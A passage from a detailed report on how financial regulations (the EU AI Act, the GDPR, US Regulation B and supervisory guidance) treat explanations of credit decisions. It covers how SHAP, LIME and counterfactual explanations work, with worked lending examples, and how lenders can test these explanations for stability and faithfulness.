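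It may have to negotiate for some time, because Article 13 is one of the postponed rules, as the dates in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13* show. The exemption for older systems applies here too, and more clearly than to Article 86, because the instructions are the kind of product requirement that the grace period is meant to delay. A lender that buys a credit model in 2026 and never has it redesigned might never receive instructions under Article 13.

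The Omnibus also weakened the Act's duty to train staff. Article 4 originally required providers and deployers to ensure that the people operating their AI systems had a sufficient level of "AI literacy". Now they only have to take measures to support the development of that literacy. The European Union explains in the preamble that the stricter duty did not suit every kind of organisation and was a particular burden on small companies. The stricter duty did not mention explanation methods, but it was the part of the Act most likely to lead lenders to teach loan officers about the limits of those methods.

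### What financial supervisors expect

Supervisors of banks and insurers mainly want to know whether a firm understands its own risks, so their guidance covers limitations in more depth than the statutes do. But most of that guidance concerns the model rather than the methods used to explain it, and most of the communication they recommend takes place inside the firm.

The main American document was SR 11-7, issued in 2011, until three banking agencies replaced it in April 2026 with SR 26-2, published in full in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The agencies write that using a model effectively depends on clearly understanding its limitations, and that users of its output benefit from "understanding and communicating limitations". When a bank urgently needs to use a model before it has finished validating it, they write, good practice includes informing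 "relevant stakeholders" of the limitations. The agencies do not define that phrase, but in guidance about a bank's internal controls it most naturally means managers and staff who rely on the model, so an applicant refused by the bank could hardly demand anything under the guidance.

The guidance is not enforceable. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the agency that supervises national banks, says that examiners will not criticise a bank for not following it. Examiners can still act if poor management of a model leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. The OCC also rescinded its 1997 guidance on how to examine credit scoring models. The agencies expect the new guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

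The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, so in the system that Pratama and Tseng audited, it would cover the credit model but not the language model that got the reasons wrong. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies tell banks to use their general risk management to decide on controls for such tools. In April the agencies said they planned to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including generative AI, so this gap may not be permanent.

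A bank could also apply the guidance to its explanation method. The agencies define a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. SHAP arguably fits this definition, because it uses statistical sampling to estimate a number for each input. A bank that treated SHAP as a model would validate it separately and record its limitations. The agencies mention "interpretability measures" as a practical way to assess whether a model is sound, but they do not discuss whether the measures themselves need validation.

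Other countries' guidance has similar limits. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed guidelines from five countries and found that only a couple explicitly mention explainability. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority expects banks to communicate a model's merits and limitations to its users and other stakeholders. Canada's draft guideline E-23, from November 2023, expects model validators to ensure that relevant stakeholders can understand the model. Canada's supervisor finalised the guideline in September 2025, and it takes effect on 1 May 2027. Neither the UK nor the Canadian document requires a firm to report how well its explanations match the model.

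The guidelines differ more on models that firms buy from others. Japan's supervisor accepts that a firm may have to validate such a model using the best information available. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates is much stricter, and lets a firm treat a third-party model as fit for purpose only if the firm fully understands it. Many British firms would struggle to meet that standard, since they told the Bank of England that they only partly understood the AI they used.

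Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also point out that the guidelines they reviewed do not explicitly cover what a firm owes to customers affected by a model. They think supervisors should add these duties, including giving customers simple explanations and a way to complain.

The International Association of Insurance Supervisors came closest to addressing disclosure of explanation methods' limitations in a 2025 paper on supervising insurers' use of AI. As Pérez-Cruz and colleagues summarise it, supervisors should require insurers to explain the outcomes of their AI systems meaningfully, especially where these materially affect customers. An insurer might get permission to use a complex system only if it also uses a tool such as SHAP or LIME, "with recognition of the limitations of such techniques". If the risks are high or the explanation tools have limitations, the insurer could consider a simpler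 model.

This guidance covers the limitations of the explanation itself, but it does not specify who has to recognise them or whether the insurer has to tell anyone. The association's own example of a SHAP explanation for a customer attributes 40% of the impact on a premium to driving history, 30% to vehicle type and 20% to location, without any caveat. A customer could easily conclude that a clean driving record would have cut the premium by 40%, which the figures do not show.

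Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, writing in a personal capacity for the Financial Stability Institute, propose relaxing the explainability requirement in some cases. They object that under current guidelines, a model that nobody can explain gets a higher risk rating, which means the guidelines are applied more strictly, so the requirement is strictest for the models that are hardest to explain. They suggest that supervisors accept complex models with limited explainability if the models perform better and firms add adequate safeguards. For models that calculate how much capital a bank must hold, supervisors could restrict the types of risk involved or set a minimum for the result.

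The proposal is sensible for bank capital, because a supervisor can compare the model's predictions with later losses, and a capital floor limits the damage if the model is wrong. It is much less convincing for decisions about individuals. A capital floor does not help a refused applicant, nor does knowing that the model is right about most other people, and both Regulation B and the GDPR entitle applicants to reasons however well the model performs. The proposal would also make honest disclosure more important, because a firm that relies on safeguards instead of explanation should not give explanations that suggest it fully understands the model.

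### Scoring explanation methods against the AI Act

Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, try to establish which explanation method an organisation should use to comply with the AI Act. They scored ten methods that work with any type of model, including SHAP, LIME, several that build rules or decision trees, and two that look for small changes or missing features that affect the output.

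The researchers started from 30 surveys of explanation methods and chose methods that at least ten of the surveys cited. They scored each method from 1 to 5 on seven properties, such as whether an explanation includes only inputs that mattered, whether it is stable, and whether it is short. ChatGPT produced the first estimates, which the researchers checked against the literature, changing every one. They ran no experiments on the methods.

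The legal part of the work was to decide which properties each part of the Act requires. For Article 86, a legal expert on the team concluded that an explanation must include all relevant inputs and no irrelevant ones, be stable and be short. The expert counted resistance to deliberate manipulation as a partial requirement. The article contains none of these terms. The list is a thoughtful interpretation of its phrase "clear and meaningful", and another lawyer could produce a different one.

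The final score combines the two halves. Sovrano and colleagues divide each mark by 5 and average the marks within three groups (faithfulness, robustness and complexity), giving partial requirements half weight. They then average the three groups. SHAP comes first for Article 86:

(1.00 + 0.80 + 0.60) ÷ 3 = 0.80

Anchors, which looks for a short rule that is enough to determine the model's output, is second with 0.68. RuleSHAP, which uses SHAP to build rules, is third with 0.67. LIME is not in the top three, and the score calculated from its marks is 0.40. SHAP also ranks first for Article 13 and for the technical documentation that Article 11 requires providers to prepare.

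The result for Anchors shows why these scores should not be treated as compliance grades. Anchors has the lowest possible mark for stability, which Sovrano and colleagues list as mandatory under Article 86. It still ranks second because its rules are very short and averaging lets a strength in one property offset a failure in another, which a court would not necessarily allow. Even a method with the lowest mark on every property would score 0.20, so it is also misleading to read the score as a percentage of alignment with the law, a reading the paper suggests at one point.

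Sovrano and colleagues found that changing their legal weights by up to 0.2 in either direction did not alter the rankings. But they did not vary the methods' marks, which come from expert judgement and influence the rankings at least as much. SHAP's perfect marks for including the right inputs also assume exact calculation. Many organisations use faster approximations, which Sovrano and colleagues acknowledge can be less faithful.

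The paper acknowledges most of this. It scores the ten methods only relative to one another and states that the scores do not prove legal compliance. The scores are useful for drawing up a shortlist. But a lender that wrote "we use SHAP, the highest-scoring method under the AI Act" in a disclosure would be citing a published opinion about SHAP in general, not evidence about its own model, settings or reference data. The Act also does not require or approve any particular method.

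### The rules compared

The table covers the main rules and guidance. The last column is about the limitations of the explanation, not those of the model or the decision.

| Rule | Who tells whom | About what | Since when | Does it reach the explanation's limitations? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The organisation behind an automated decision, sometimes the score's provider, tells the affected person on request | The procedure and principles actually applied to their data | May 2018, with the Court's interpretation from February 2025 | No, but the explanation has to match what happened |
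| AI Act, Article 86 | The deployer tells the affected person on request | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026, though perhaps not yet for existing systems | No |
| US Regulation B | The lender tells the refused applicant | The specific principal reasons | The 1970s | No, but the reasons have to be accurate |
| AI Act, Article 13 | The provider tells the deployer | The system's capabilities and limitations, including any ability to explain its output | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Arguably, if the system has a built-in explanation feature |
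| US guidance SR 26-2 | The bank tells model users and "relevant stakeholders" | The model's limitations | April 2026, not enforceable | Only if the bank treats the explanation method as a model |
| UK principles for banks | The bank tells model users and other stakeholders | The model's merits and limitations | Published May 2023 | Not expressly |
| Canada's guideline E-23 | Validators make sure that stakeholders can understand the model (2023 draft) | How the model works | 1 May 2027 | Not expressly |
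| Insurance supervisors' paper | The insurer explains outcomes, in a depth that suits each audience | The outcomes of its AI systems | 2025, as guidance for supervisors | Yes, but without specifying whom the insurer must tell |

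## Testing feature attributions before showing them

A lender that puts feature attributions in its refusal letters needs to know whether they are accurate, because Regulation B and the GDPR require reasons that match how the decision was made. But there is rarely one correct set of attributions, because SHAP and LIME depend on settings that change the result and that the person running the software may not have deliberately chosen.

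### How SHAP divides the credit

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, which treats the inputs as a team that produced the output together. It divides the credit using a rule that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for sharing the proceeds of a cooperative game. The attribution for input i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! ÷ d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

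- φᵢ is the attribution for input i.
- d is the number of inputs.
- S is a group of inputs that does not include i, and |S| is the number of inputs in it.
- Σ means adding up the results for every possible S, including the empty group.
- v(S) is the model's average output when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the rest have values from the reference data.
- v(S ∪ {i}) is the same average with input i also fixed at the applicant's value.
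- The exclamation mark means a factorial, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1 = 6, and 0! is 1.

The second bracket is the change in the output when i is added to the inputs already fixed. If we fill in the applicant's details one at a time in random order, the first bracket is a weight equal to the probability that exactly the inputs in S come before i. The attribution is therefore the average change that i makes over all possible orders.

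Given a value function v, the Shapley formula is the only rule that satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions, including that the attributions add up to the gap between the applicant's score and the reference average. But the proof does not specify v, which depends on the reference data and on how the method treats correlated inputs, so two lenders can both apply the formula correctly and get different reasons for the same refusal.

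The number of samples matters too. An exact calculation needs v for every group of inputs, which means 131,072 groups for 17 inputs and over a billion for 30. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, put the practical limit at about 20 inputs. Beyond that, general-purpose versions of SHAP use only a random sample of groups or orders. With randomly sampled orders, halving the typical error takes four times as many samples. Martens and colleagues give the example of a lender that runs approximate SHAP twice with different random seeds and gets two different sets of "important" inputs. TreeSHAP, a version for models built from decision trees, avoids this problem because it can calculate the values exactly.

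### How the reference data changes the main reason

The invented lender's formula is 500 + income − 2 × debt, and its applicant has an income of 30, debt of 12 and a score of 506. Suppose the reference data is all applicants, who have an average income of 40 and average debt of 5. The values of v are:

- neither input fixed: 500 + 40 − 10 = 530
- income fixed: 500 + 30 − 10 = 520
- debt fixed: 500 + 40 − 24 = 516
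- both fixed: 506

With two inputs there are two possible orders, so each weight is ½. Income gets ½ × (520 − 530) + ½ × (506 − 516) = −10, and debt gets ½ × (516 − 530) + ½ × (506 − 520) = −14.

For a model that is a weighted sum, there is a shortcut, which Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) set out in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*:

attribution = weight × (applicant's value − reference average)

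The table uses it to compare the applicant with all applicants and then with approved applicants only.

| Reference data | Income | Debt | Main reason for refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants (income 40, debt 5) | 1 × (30 − 40) = −10 | −2 × (12 − 5) = −14 | Debt |
| Approved applicants (income 60, debt 4) | 1 × (30 − 60) = −30 | −2 × (12 − 4) = −16 | Income |

Both rows are correct, and they describe the same model and applicant. The first explains why the applicant scored lower than a typical applicant, and the second explains why they scored lower than a typical person who gets a loan. The second seems closer to what a refused applicant wants to know. However, an attribution of −30 could make them think they need to earn 30 more, when 14 more would have been enough.

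### How correlated inputs share credit

A separate model adds 40 points for a high income and ignores rent. In its data, everyone with a high income pays a high rent, and nobody else does. High incomes are rare enough that the average bonus is practically zero. An applicant with a high income and a high rent gets the 40 points, and SHAP has to divide them between income and rent.

The value of v is 0 with neither input fixed, 40 with only income fixed, and 40 with both fixed. The two main forms of SHAP differ only in the value they give when rent alone is fixed.

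*Interventional* SHAP keeps the applicant's rent and draws incomes from the reference data as if the two were unrelated. Nearly all of those incomes are low, so v(rent) is 0:

- income: ½ × (40 − 0) + ½ × (40 − 0) = 40
- rent: ½ × (0 − 0) + ½ × (40 − 40) = 0

*Observational* SHAP draws incomes only from people whose rent matches the applicant's. They all have high incomes, so v(rent) is 40:

- income: ½ × (40 − 0) + ½ × (40 − 40) = 20
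- rent: ½ × (40 − 0) + ½ × (40 − 40) = 20

The interventional form of feature attribution shows which inputs the model uses, while the observational form shows how much knowing each input tells us about the score. Chen and colleagues call the first "true to the model" and the second "true to the data", and argue that the right choice depends on the application.

They tested interventional and observational SHAP on a model trained to predict defaults on real loans. For each applicant, they ranked the inputs with each method and reset up to ten of them to their averages, starting with the highest ranked. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This is expected because the observational ranking can include inputs the model does not use, and resetting those cannot change its output. In a second experiment, they simulated patients' responses to a drug using 40 of 1,000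 genes. The observational ranking found more of those 40 genes.

A refusal letter should use the interventional form, because it would be false to list rent as a reason for the refusal. An auditor might also want the observational form, because it can attribute part of a decision to a protected characteristic that the lender removed from the model but that other inputs still reflect.

A drawback of the interventional form is that it runs the model on invented people, such as someone with a low income and a high rent. The training data included no one like that, so the model's output for them may be meaningless. Sarpong and Commey still recommend the interventional form as the default for tree models on tabular data, with a discussion of the observational form where inputs are closely related. TreeSHAP offers versions of both, so a reader told only "we used SHAP" can't tell whether rent would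 get 0 or 20.

### How LIME fits its simple model

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?* It works in six steps:

1. Describe the case in terms that a person can read, such as which words a text contains.
2. Make a number of altered copies (N) by removing some of those elements. For tables of numbers, software usually varies the values instead.
3. Run the model on each copy and record the output.
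4. Give each copy a weight of exp(−D² ÷ σ²), where D is its distance from the original case and σ is the width of the neighbourhood.
5. Choose a limited number of elements (K) to appear in the explanation.
6. Find the weighted sum of those elements that best matches the model's outputs. "Best" means the smallest total of weight × (model's output − weighted sum)² over all the copies. The coefficients of that sum are the attributions.

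The user has to choose N, K, σ and a distance measure. The width σ is probably the hardest to choose, because it defines what "near this case" means. A copy at distance σ gets 37% of the weight of an identical copy, and one at 2σ gets under 2%.

Suppose the invented lender uses LIME to explain the refusal instead of the score. The applicant is 14 points short of the cut-off. If the neighbourhood is narrow, the lender would refuse almost every copy that carries much weight, so LIME shows no effect from income or debt. If the neighbourhood is wide enough to include many approvals, LIME shows that higher income helps and higher debt hurts. Each result is correct for its neighbourhood, but only the second would help the applicant.

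Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if a model is highly non-linear even close to the case being explained, there may be no weighted sum that describes it faithfully. They point out that the user can measure the fit on the altered copies and show it to whoever reads the explanation. A lender should at least record this figure for every letter, since a poor fit is a good reason not to send the letter. A good fit is weaker evidence in favour of sending it, because the fit is measured only on artificial applicants in a neighbourhood that the lender chose.

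Lundberg and Lee proved that LIME's fitting procedure gives exactly the Shapley values that SHAP is based on if it uses one particular set of weights and no limit on the number of inputs. LIME's usual weights are different, so the two methods will probably disagree sometimes.

### The disagreement problem

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) named this problem in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies who all used methods like LIME and SHAP in their daily work. Twenty-two almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 (84%) had often found that the methods disagreed. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

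All but one of the interviewees thought the raw numbers from different methods were not comparable. They cared more about which inputs ranked highest, in what order, and whether each one raised or lowered the result. Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. The right-hand column of the table shows the results of applying them to the invented lender's two sets of attributions, one calculated against all applicants and one against approved applicants.

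| Measure | What it compares | Result for the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of top inputs that appear in both explanations | 1 |
| Rank agreement | Share that appear in both in the same position | 0 |
| Sign agreement | Share that appear in both with the same direction | 1 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share that appear in both with the same position and direction | 0 |
| Rank correlation | How similarly the explanations order a chosen set of inputs, from −1 to 1 | −1 |
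| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of pairs of chosen inputs in the same order in both | 0 |

So the two explanations agree perfectly or not at all, depending on the measure. Feature and sign agreement are enough if the lender's letters list both reasons in no particular order, but the lender needs rank agreement if the letters name one principal reason.

Krishna and colleagues then ran LIME, a sampling version of SHAP and four methods based on gradients (how the output responds to tiny changes in the inputs). The four datasets covered criminal defendants, German loan applicants, news articles and photographs. For a neural network trained on the defendants' records, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for some defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger for the loan applicants, perhaps because that dataset has 20 inputs instead of seven. It was worst for the news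 articles, where most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of the top words in the same position. On photographs, LIME and SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 over large segments of each image, but two of the gradient methods had a correlation of 0.001 over individual pixels.

The researchers used enough samples for the attributions to stabilize, so random noise probably explains little of the disagreement. The disagreement was also at least as strong for neural networks as for logistic regression, which is a problem for lenders because they need explanations most for complex models.

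The study's best-known figure is that 86% of responses showed either an arbitrary rule for choosing between explanations or no idea how to choose. It comes from a separate online survey in which only 14 people answered the relevant question. Seven had personal rules, such as using a favourite method, five had no way to decide, and two used a measure of faithfulness. This is too few people to estimate how common arbitrary choices are, but the reasons they and other participants gave are still worrying. About a third of their reasons for choosing one of two conflicting explanations were that it matched their intuition better, and choosing this way can hide a model's mistakes.

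Later work has mostly looked for the causes of disagreement. *GRANITE* (2026) attributes it to two choices: how a method handles the inputs it leaves out, and how it treats the joint effects of inputs. It proposes a method for finding regions of the data where explanations agree. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a study of flood detection from radar images, extends the term to disagreement within a single method when its settings change. Sarpong and Commey argue that disagreement is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share underlying choices. The lender's two sets of attributions support their view, because the disagreement comes entirely from the reference data.

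Explanations can differ between models as well as between methods. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared pairs of different models that gave the same prediction for the same case, using 20 datasets. In 76.8% of the pairs, at least one of the top three inputs differed, and in 8.0% the models had no top-three input in common. In census data, a person's sex could be among the top three for a logistic regression but not for a tree model that made the same prediction. Each explanation may be faithful to its own model. A lender that replaces its model should therefore expect its letters to change even for applicants whose result stays the same, and it has to repeat its tests.

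### Rerunning the method

The easiest test is to explain the same cases several times with the same settings and different random seeds. Conti and colleagues used 50 runs for each case, a reasonable number to copy. The lender should count how often the reasons printed in its letters change. If the letters give four reasons, it can ignore changes in the fifth. If the printed reasons do change, it can increase the number of samples until the changes stop.

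The lender should then make small changes to the applicant's data, such as raising the debt from 12 to 12.1, and explain the case again. A change in the reasons is harder to interpret here. As Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024) point out in *Why do explanations fail?*, the model itself may behave erratically around that case, and a faithful explanation would reflect that. Checking whether the score also jumped can help distinguish an erratic model from an erratic explanation.

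Passing these tests does not show that an explanation is true. TreeSHAP, for example, passes the first test automatically because it uses no random samples. A lender also cannot rely on tests of the same method on another company's model, because stability depends on both the model and the method (*Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair*, 2026).

### Varying the settings

Next, the lender should list the settings it could reasonably defend and run the method with each. These include the reference data and the treatment of correlated inputs for SHAP, and the width of the neighbourhood for LIME. The lender should then record the share of applicants whose main reason changes, and who they are.

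For the invented lender, the main reason depends on the reference group whenever income plus twice the debt is between 50 and 68. The applicant's total is 54. Someone with the same income and a debt of 20 has a total of 70, and their main reason is "debt" with either reference group. The lender can state that reason with some confidence, but the first applicant's letter should probably mention both income and debt.

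This test cannot show which setting is right, even when the ground truth is known. The invented lender's formula is completely known, but it does not determine whether to compare the applicant with all applicants or only with approved ones. The lender has to decide which question its letter should answer, preferably before seeing the reasons each setting produces.

### Comparing methods

Many apparent disagreements disappear when the methods are set up in the same way. Sarpong and Commey propose checking this in four steps:

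1. Confirm that both methods explain the same output and group the inputs in the same way. One may be explaining the score and the other the decision.
2. Compare their reference data and their treatment of missing inputs.
3. Measure each method's sampling error by comparing it with a much longer run.
4. Treat the disagreement as real only if everything so far matches.

If two explanations really disagree, they cannot both be accurate answers to the same question, but the disagreement doesn't show which one is wrong. Agreement is also only weak evidence that they are accurate. For example, LIME and interventional SHAP both run the model on unrealistic cases, so the same strange outputs could distort both explanations.

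Developers can even train a model so that explanation methods agree more about it. Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023) did this in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* by adding a penalty for disagreement between two gradient methods. On housing data, those methods' pairwise rank agreement rose from 87% to 96%. Agreement between LIME and another gradient method, neither of which was in the penalty, rose from 56% to 79%. On a different dataset, the training reduced accuracy by less than two percentage points. The researchers say that greater agreement does not in itself make a model more interpretable. It could mean that the model has become simpler and easier to explain, but a lender would have to check this separately.

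### Altering the inputs

To test faithfulness, the lender changes inputs and checks whether the output changes as the attributions predict. Measured against all applicants, the refused applicant's income had an attribution of −10, so raising that income to the average of 40 should add 10 points, and the score does rise from 506 to 516. Reducing the debt to 5 should add 14 points, and it does. Infidelity, a summary measure, is the average squared gap between the predicted and actual changes, and is zero here.

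It is also zero for the attributions against approved applicants. Raising income to 60 adds exactly 30 points, and reducing debt to 4 adds exactly 16. Two explanations with different main reasons can both pass a faithfulness test perfectly, so passing does not show which reason belongs in the letter.

The test works better on the rent example. From the observational attributions, an engineer would expect replacing the high rent with a low one to lower the applicant's score by 20 points, but the score doesn't change. The engineer would also expect a low income to lower the score by 20 points, but it falls by 40. The engineer would be right to reject these attributions as an account of what the model uses, although observational SHAP measures something else.

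An unexpected result is harder to interpret with a real model. No one in this data has both a high income and a low rent, so a complex model might give such a person an arbitrary score. The output may then change because the case is unrealistic, even if the altered input is unimportant.

One solution is to delete the supposedly important inputs from the training data, train a new model and check whether accuracy falls more than it does when inputs are deleted at random. According to *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair*, many popular methods did no better than random on a well-known benchmark of this kind. But retraining takes a lot of computation, and it tests a new model instead of the one in use. It can also make a correct attribution look wrong. If the lender deletes income, the new model can learn the same rule from rent and lose no accuracy.

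The first of two further checks worth adding is to replace the model's learned parameters with random numbers and explain the same cases again. If the explanations barely change, they cannot be describing what the model learned. Sarpong and Commey report that two methods for explaining image models fail this check. They stress that passing is only a minimum requirement, because a method can pass and still be useless.

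The second check creates a ground truth by training a copy of the lender's model on data with a planted shortcut. For instance, the lender might alter the data so that loans whose reference number ends in 7 default much more often. After confirming that the copy uses the shortcut, the lender checks whether the explanation method ranks that digit near the top. If the method misses such an obvious rule, it is not fit for refusal letters. Finding the rule is encouraging, but it does not prove that the method explains the real model correctly, because the test covers only a simple rule in a copy.

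No single number summarises the quality of a feature attribution. Shanklin and colleagues proved that common faithfulness tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Sarpong and Commey recommend that researchers use at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability, and report any disagreement between measures.

### Recording the results

A result is of little use later if nobody knows what produced it. For each test, the lender should record:

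- the version of the model and the output that it explained (score, probability or decision)
- how it grouped the inputs
- the reference data and the treatment of correlated inputs
- the number of samples, the random seeds and, for LIME, the width of the neighbourhood
- which cases it tested and how it chose them
- the results for every method and setting it tried, including those it decided not to use

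The last item makes it harder to choose a flattering explanation and ignore the others. It also helps to write down in advance what result would stop the letters from going out, for example if the main reason changes between runs for more than 1% of applicants. The 1% is only an illustration, as no source gives an accepted threshold.

### The theoretical limit

Even an exactly calculated explanation of a model's output for one person may reveal nothing about how the model treats anyone else. Ulrike von Luxburg, a professor of machine learning theory at the University of Tübingen, is due to argue this in an invited talk in Paris on 9 December 2026, according to the programme of NeurIPS (2026), a major machine learning conference. The talk's title begins "Why informative explanations only exist for simple functions" and then refers to the consequences for the EU's AI Act.

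*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025), by Günther, Szabados and colleagues including von Luxburg, contains the proofs. It starts with all the models that a reader considers possible. Learning the applicant's score narrows these to F_predict, the models that would give that score. Learning the explanation narrows them further to F_explain, the models that would give both the score and the explanation. The explanation is *informative* if, for some other applicants picked at random, there is some chance that F_explain rules out a combination of scores that F_predict allows.

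If the refused applicant knows that the lender's model is a weighted sum and that the average applicant has an income of 40 and debt of 5, they can work out the entire model from the attributions. The weight on income is −10 ÷ (30 − 40) = 1, and the weight on debt is −14 ÷ (12 − 5) = −2. With these weights, the score of 506 implies a starting value of 500.

Suppose the applicant knows only that the model is a decision tree with any number of levels. The SHAP values depend on the model's average output and on its outputs for people who share at least one exact value with the applicant, such as an income of exactly 30. A deep enough tree can put each applicant who shares no exact value in a separate, tiny region that excludes everyone who does. It can then give the applicants in those regions any scores without changing the SHAP values. The applicant therefore can't tell from the explanation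 whether someone with an income of 31 and debt of 11 would get 400 or 600.

If the reader knows that the tree has at most K levels, SHAP becomes informative, because such a tree has at most 2^K compartments. Günther and colleagues prove similar results for gradients and for Anchors, except when an Anchors rule is always right. They also show that SHAP can be uninformative for very simple models when two inputs always move together, as income and rent do in the earlier example. The SHAP values then depend partly on combinations of inputs that no real applicant could have.

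These results hold even if the lender is honest and there are no sampling errors, so better software cannot avoid them. But "uninformative" here means only that the explanation rules nothing out with certainty, even if some of the remaining models are very implausible. Günther and colleagues leave arguments from probability to future research, and they accept that explanations can still be useful for exploring data or finding bugs.

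The positive results are also modest. Limiting a decision tree to 30 levels makes SHAP informative in principle, but such a tree can have over a billion compartments, so knowing the limit would hardly help an applicant. The researchers call informativeness necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation.

The consequences for the AI Act are less clear than the talk's title might suggest. An accurate list of the factors in one refusal could satisfy Article 86 without predicting anyone else's result. But people use explanations to decide what to do next. An applicant who sees "debt" on the list will probably assume that slightly less debt would have meant a slightly better score, which the attribution does not support for a complex model.

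Von Luxburg's proposed solution is to add concrete, valid interpretations to explanations, and the earlier tests can supply some of these. For example, the lender could draw 1,000 random applicants with incomes and debts close to the refused applicant's and check whether paying off some debt raises each one's score. If it always does, the lender can say with 95% confidence that the advice fails for fewer than about 0.3% of such people. This gives the applicant a tested statement about cases close to their own, which the attribution alone does not. It is not a proof, because the theorem for trees of unlimited depth still holds after any finite number of explanations.

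## Testing counterfactual explanations before showing them

A counterfactual explanation is easier to check than a feature attribution because the lender can run the changed application through the model. But a true counterfactual can still be bad advice. It describes one of many possible changes and applies to one version of the model, and the applicant may be unable to make that change or may gain nothing from it.

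### How the search works

The software looks for the nearest application that the model would approve. König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, write the problem as:

minimise c(x, x′) over all x′, subject to L(x′) = 1

- x is the refused application.
- x′ is an altered copy of it.
- c(x, x′) is the cost of the change, usually some measure of distance.
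- L(x′) = 1 means that the model approves the copy.

The lender also supplies a list of inputs that may change, so that the search does not tell people to become younger.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed a way to find counterfactuals with standard training software. The software minimises λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′), where x is the original input, x′ is the counterfactual, f(x′) is the new score, y′ is the target score and d is the distance between x and x′. It raises the weight λ until the new score is close enough to the target. Because the software can get stuck on a solution that is better only than those near it, they start from several random points and keep the best result. Different starting points can therefore lead to different advice.

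The search for a counterfactual can also fail. *RecourseBench* (Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues, 2026) compared 27 methods on up to 50 refused cases per dataset. On one credit dataset, Wachter's method found a working counterfactual for every applicant when the model was linear, but for only 70% when it was a small neural network. The worst method succeeded for 50%. The lender should run every counterfactual through the real model before showing it to the applicant.

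### How the distance measure picks the advice

The refused applicant, with an income of 30 and debt of 12, is 14 points short. Any of these changes brings them to exactly 520:

- raising income by 14
- cutting debt by 7
- raising income by 4 and cutting debt by 5

The table shows the size of each change under three measures. The last column uses the one Wachter and colleagues suggest as a first choice, which divides each change by the input's median absolute deviation (how far a typical applicant is from the median). Here that deviation is 20 for income and 4 for debt.

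| Change | Total change | Straight-line distance | Total change, adjusted for spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income +14 | 14 | 14 | 14 ÷ 20 = 0.70 |
| Debt −7 | 7 | 7 | 7 ÷ 4 = 1.75 |
| Income +4, debt −5 | 9 | √(16 + 25) ≈ 6.4 | 4 ÷ 20 + 5 ÷ 4 = 1.45 |
| Nearest of the three | Debt −7 | Income +4, debt −5 | Income +14 |

Each change ranks first under one setting, so whether the applicant hears about debt, income or both depends on a setting they will never see. The formula does not determine which setting is right.

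Some distance measures are clearly worse than others, though. Wachter and colleagues trained a network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. With plain squared distance, the search produced counterfactuals with earlier grade averages of −1.6 for one student and 8.4 for another. With the spread-adjusted measure, it did not change earlier grades.

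### Many valid answers

Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, give an example in which the choice of counterfactual matters more. A 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000 has been refused a loan, and there are five valid counterfactuals. The one that changes the fewest inputs raises her income to €28,000 and changes her gender to male. The one at the smallest distance raises her income to €26,000, makes her job permanent and changes her age to 31. Only the first reveals that the model uses gender, so a provider could pick the explanation that suits it.

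Counterfactual explanations vary even when nobody is selecting among them. In experiments by Hinns and colleagues with DiCE, a popular family of methods, changing the random seed of the search altered the explanations more than retraining the model with a new seed did. Switching to another DiCE method had an even larger effect. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) shows ten algorithms producing widely different explanations for one applicant in an Australian credit dataset.

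A model may use an input even if a counterfactual leaves it unchanged. In the law school example, the same network scored all the students, but the final counterfactuals changed race for the Black students and not for the white students. A white student reading their own explanation would have seen no sign that the network used race.

To test for this, the lender can run the search with several seeds and distance measures, discard duplicates and failures, and count what remains. It should also measure how different the answers are. Ahmed and colleagues use the average distance between pairs:

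spread = 2 ÷ (m × (m − 1)) × Σ d(cᵢ, cⱼ)

Here m is the number of valid counterfactuals, and the sum covers every pair. For the invented lender's three alternatives, the total changes within each pair are 21, 15 and 6, so the spread is 42 ÷ 3 = 14. The alternatives' average distance from the applicant is 10.

Distance from the applicant matters as well as variety, because offering more alternatives is not much help if the applicant can't achieve most of them. Ahmed and colleagues had four methods produce up to five counterfactuals each for applicants in a German credit dataset. With a neural network, the most varied sets had a spread of 1.07, compared with 0.26 for the least varied, but were nearly five times as far from the applicant.

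### Changes that people cannot make

Holding age and sex constant excludes only the most obviously impossible changes. In the user study *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025), one participant ruled out any credit score above 780 because reaching one would take years of on-time payments. Another could not realistically raise their income by more than 20% without changing jobs.

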